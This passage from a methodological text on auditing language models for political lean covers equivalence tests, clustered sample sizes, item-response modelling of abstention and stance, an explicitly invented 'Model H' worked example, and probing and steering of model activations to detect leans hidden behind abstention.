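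The two tests together have four possible outcomes. If the interval lies inside the range and includes 50%, the model is neutral by the chosen standard. If it lies inside the range but excludes 50%, the model leans, but too little to matter by that standard. If it excludes 50% and extends beyond the range, the model leans, possibly enough to matter. If it includes 50% and extends beyond the range, the evaluator needs more data.

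The neutral range on a rating scale should reflect how much of the scale the model uses. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer a workplace questionnaire as Lithuanian employees. Within one questionnaire, the answers had a standard deviation of 0.79 points for the simulated employees and 1.19 for real ones. Models may use the scale differently when giving their own answers, but an average close to the midpoint could still be a large lean for a model whose ratings rarely leave the middle. The model's ratings on settled questions show how far from the midpoint its answers can get.

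An audit also needs a plan for testing many items, because with 80% power on each of 50 items, a perfectly neutral model would fail about ten of the tests.

### Why many wordings count for more than many repeats

The sample sizes above assume independent answers. Answers to the same wording tend to resemble one another, so 400 of them may contain much less information than 400 answers to different wordings. If each wording gets m answers, the effective number is

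n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between wordings. These are the effective numbers when ρ is 0.2:

| Wordings | Answers to each | Total answers | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 45 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 143 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 250 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 |

With ten wordings, the effective number of independent answers can never exceed 50, however often the evaluator repeats each wording. At temperature zero, ρ is close to 1, so the effective number is about ten.

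The wordings also need to come from different sources, because the formula can't detect a slant they all share, as some of Chalkidis's templates did. Each wording should appear equally often with each option order, so that order effects cancel out within that wording.

Answers from the same conversation need similar treatment. Timoneda checked his results using standard errors that grouped the three answers in each conversation.

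### Modelling abstention and stance separately

Scoring abstentions as the midpoint can hide a model's lean, as it did for DeepSeek in Timoneda's audit, but dropping them is also misleading. Suppose a model abstains in 80 of 100 answers, supports the petrol tax in 18 and opposes it in two. Without the abstentions, its average is +0.8 on a scale from −1 to +1. That looks like firm support, although most users would never see the model take a side.

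Anyone who drops the abstentions also assumes that the missing answers would have split like the others. Without that assumption, support could be anywhere from 18% to 98%. Timoneda calculated similar worst-case limits for how far each system's position on abortion moved with each step in the user's politics. GPT-5.5 seldom abstained, and its positions moved at least 0.32 points per step towards the user's. DeepSeek V4 Flash abstained so often that its limits ran from −2.04 to +2.76, so even the direction of the movement is uncertain.

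A better approach is to estimate how often a model abstains and then, separately, which way it leans when it answers. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, did this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. They tested ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B, along with a left-wing and a right-wing version of each that they had trained. Each of the six models responded in its own words to 105 statements, 105 times per statement. Another language model sorted each reply into one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

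The first stage covers all the replies. In its standard form, the probability of abstaining on a statement is

P(abstain) = exp(α(θ − β)) / (1 + exp(α(θ − β))).

θ is the model's general tendency to abstain. β is the tendency at which a model would abstain on this statement half the time, and α is how sharply the probability rises around that point. (The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would produce impossible probabilities.) With θ = 1 and α = 1.5, a model would abstain 82% of the time on a statement with a β of 0 and 18% of the time on one with a β of 2.

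The second stage uses only the replies that took a position. For each pair of neighbouring answers, such as "disagree" and "agree", the same formula gives the probability that a reply is the higher answer, given that it is one of the two. Here θ measures the model's lean, and each step on the scale has its own β, so the step from "disagree" to "agree" can be larger than the step from "agree" to "strongly agree".

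Standard ChatGPT abstained in 92.55% of its replies and standard Llama in 55.02%, while the left-wing and right-wing versions of ChatGPT each abstained in less than 2%. When the standard models took positions, their estimated political leanings fell between those of their left-wing and right-wing versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that such models are less biased than earlier studies claimed.

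That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model has no lean, and ChatGPT's estimated lean comes from about 7% of its replies. Falling between two deliberately partisan models is also an easy standard to meet. The scoring had no neutral category, so a balanced opinion had to count as an abstention or as a position on one side. Each statement received 630 replies, but from only six models, so its estimate may depend heavily on how the researchers trained the political versions.

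The two-stage method is still useful if the second stage includes a neutral category and the set of models is larger. The evaluator should also check whether abstention is one-sided. If a model answers left-wing statements but declines equally contested right-wing ones, the difference in abstention rates may reveal a lean before the evaluator looks at its positions.

### One invented item from start to verdict

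The following data are invented. An evaluator tests "Model H" on whether to raise the petrol tax, using 100 wordings, half favouring an increase and half favouring no change. Before collecting data, the evaluator defines neutral as choosing each side in 40% to 60% of forced choices and having an influence on advice of no more than 0.5 points in either direction on the scale from −4 to +4.

| Step | Invented result |
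|---|---|
| Free answers (400) | 320 "decline to say", 60 "neutral", 0 "no opinion", 14 for the tax, 6 against |
| Orders and directions | "Decline to say" between 78% and 82% in every version |
| Forced choices (400) | 236 for the tax (59%): 65% when it comes first, 53% when it comes second |
| Donation to either policy, compared with the same policy without it | Improved version chosen 96% of the time for the tax and 95% for no tax |
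| Donation added to the tax, compared with no tax | Tax chosen 88% of the time |
| Donation added to no tax, compared with the tax | No tax chosen 73% of the time |
| Control topics | Takes sides on pizza and slavery; doesn't know the invented law; declines about 80% of the time on ten other contested policies |
| Advice (100 pairs) | Average influence of +0.1 towards the tax, 90% interval −0.1 to +0.3 |
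| Five related tax questions in one conversation (100 conversations) | 9 conversations with all five answers on the same side |

The free answers average +0.02 if every abstention counts as zero, so Model H would look neutral in a simple audit. Among the 20 answers that took a side, 70% favoured the tax, but 20 answers are too few to tell whether the model leans that way. Model H declines at nearly the same rate in every version, takes sides on pizza and slavery, and declines on other contested policies. This pattern fits a rule against taking sides in political disputes better than it fits a response style or random answering.

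Suppose the evaluator estimates ρ at 0.1 for the forced choices. With four answers to each wording, the 400 answers count as about 308 independent ones, and the 95% confidence interval for the tax's share runs from 53% to 65%. This interval excludes 50%, so Model H leans towards the tax when it has to choose. The 90% interval runs from 54% to 64%, so the equivalence test fails. The order of the options moves the share by six points in each direction, but the tax is still ahead on average.

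The donations show that Model H leans only slightly toward the tax. When the donation goes to the side without the tax, Model H usually picks that side, so it values the donation more than the tax. If it found the two sides incomparable, its choices would have stayed near 59% after either donation. If it were indifferent and only broke ties in a biased way, either donation should have won about 95% of the time. The donation won 88% of the time on the side with the tax and 73% on the side without it, which fits a slight lean better.

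The answers to the related questions give no sign that Model H switches between firm left-wing and right-wing positions. If it favoured the same side 59% of the time on each of the five questions and answered them independently, about eight conversations in 100 would have all five answers on the same side. The advice passes its equivalence test because the whole interval lies within 0.5 points of zero.

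Model H abstains in a way that fits a rule, leans slightly towards the petrol tax, and doesn't noticeably pass that lean on in advice. An evaluator would need the same kind of evidence on many other policies before saying anything about its politics in general.

### What a model's internal activations could add

When a model's behaviour shows no lean, researchers with access to its weights can examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. They often use a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict a label from those numbers.

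Pradhan and colleagues fitted probes to the three open models in their study to predict whether the position in a prompt matched the side the model had picked when forced to choose. On policy questions left out of the fitting, the probe for Ministral 14B was right 88% of the time, against a baseline of 53%. Ministral's advice mostly followed the user's leaning, so its replies gave little sign of which side it had picked.

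Of the three models, Muse comes closest to one that abstains. It reached no verdict in most of its policy replies, yet the probe still predicted its picks better than chance, though less well than it did for the other two models.

Reading a political position from a model's activations does not show that the model leans toward it. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) finds political directions by comparing a model's activations on left-wing and right-wing statements. Those directions capture how the model distinguishes the two sides, which even a neutral model must do to summarise a debate. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) found that activations can contain information about people's political preferences that models' answers don't fully reflect, but cautions that this doesn't mean the models hold political beliefs.

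The probes in Pradhan and colleagues' study avoid part of this problem because their labels come from each model's own choices, but weaknesses in those choices also affect the probes. If a model breaks ties by picking the more cautious-sounding policy, a probe may just learn to detect cautious language. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only the text would help check for this. Singh and his co-authors made that comparison for earlier claims about introspection, and the text alone was often sufficient.

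A model may also contain information that it never uses, such as information left over from earlier processing (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). In some studies reviewed in Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), removing a property that a probe could read easily didn't necessarily reduce the model's performance much. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separated the internal features used by a probe from those used by the model. Removing the features that both used changed the model's output much more often than removing the same number that only the probe used.

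Researchers can test whether a signal affects the output by changing it and checking whether the replies change. Pradhan and colleagues pushed the models' activations away from agreement with their own picks. Qwen3.8-27B's average support for its own side fell from +1.29 to −1.76, so its advice favoured the opposite side. Ministral's advice also reversed, although about half of its replies were garbled at full strength. A random push of the same size did not have this effect.

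This shows that the signal can change advice, but not that the models normally rely on it. Deleting the signal left the replies unchanged, which the researchers suggest may be because the models store the same information elsewhere. The push was also three times as large as the natural difference between agreement and disagreement, and even at that strength, Muse's replies on moral questions barely changed. The evidence that an abstaining model has a lean that affects its output is therefore much weaker than the probe results alone might suggest.

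A more direct test would use a model that declines even forced choices on politics. Because the model gives no political answers to learn from, researchers could fit the probe to subjects on which it does choose, such as software tools. In Pradhan and colleagues' study, probes fitted to some subjects also worked on others. The researchers could then apply the probe to the petrol tax and push the signal by no more than its natural range. If the model began to favour the side that the probe had predicted, and a random push had no effect, that would be some evidence that the model leans that way despite abstaining. If the probe predicted a side but pushing the signal had no effect, the model might only be recognising the position.
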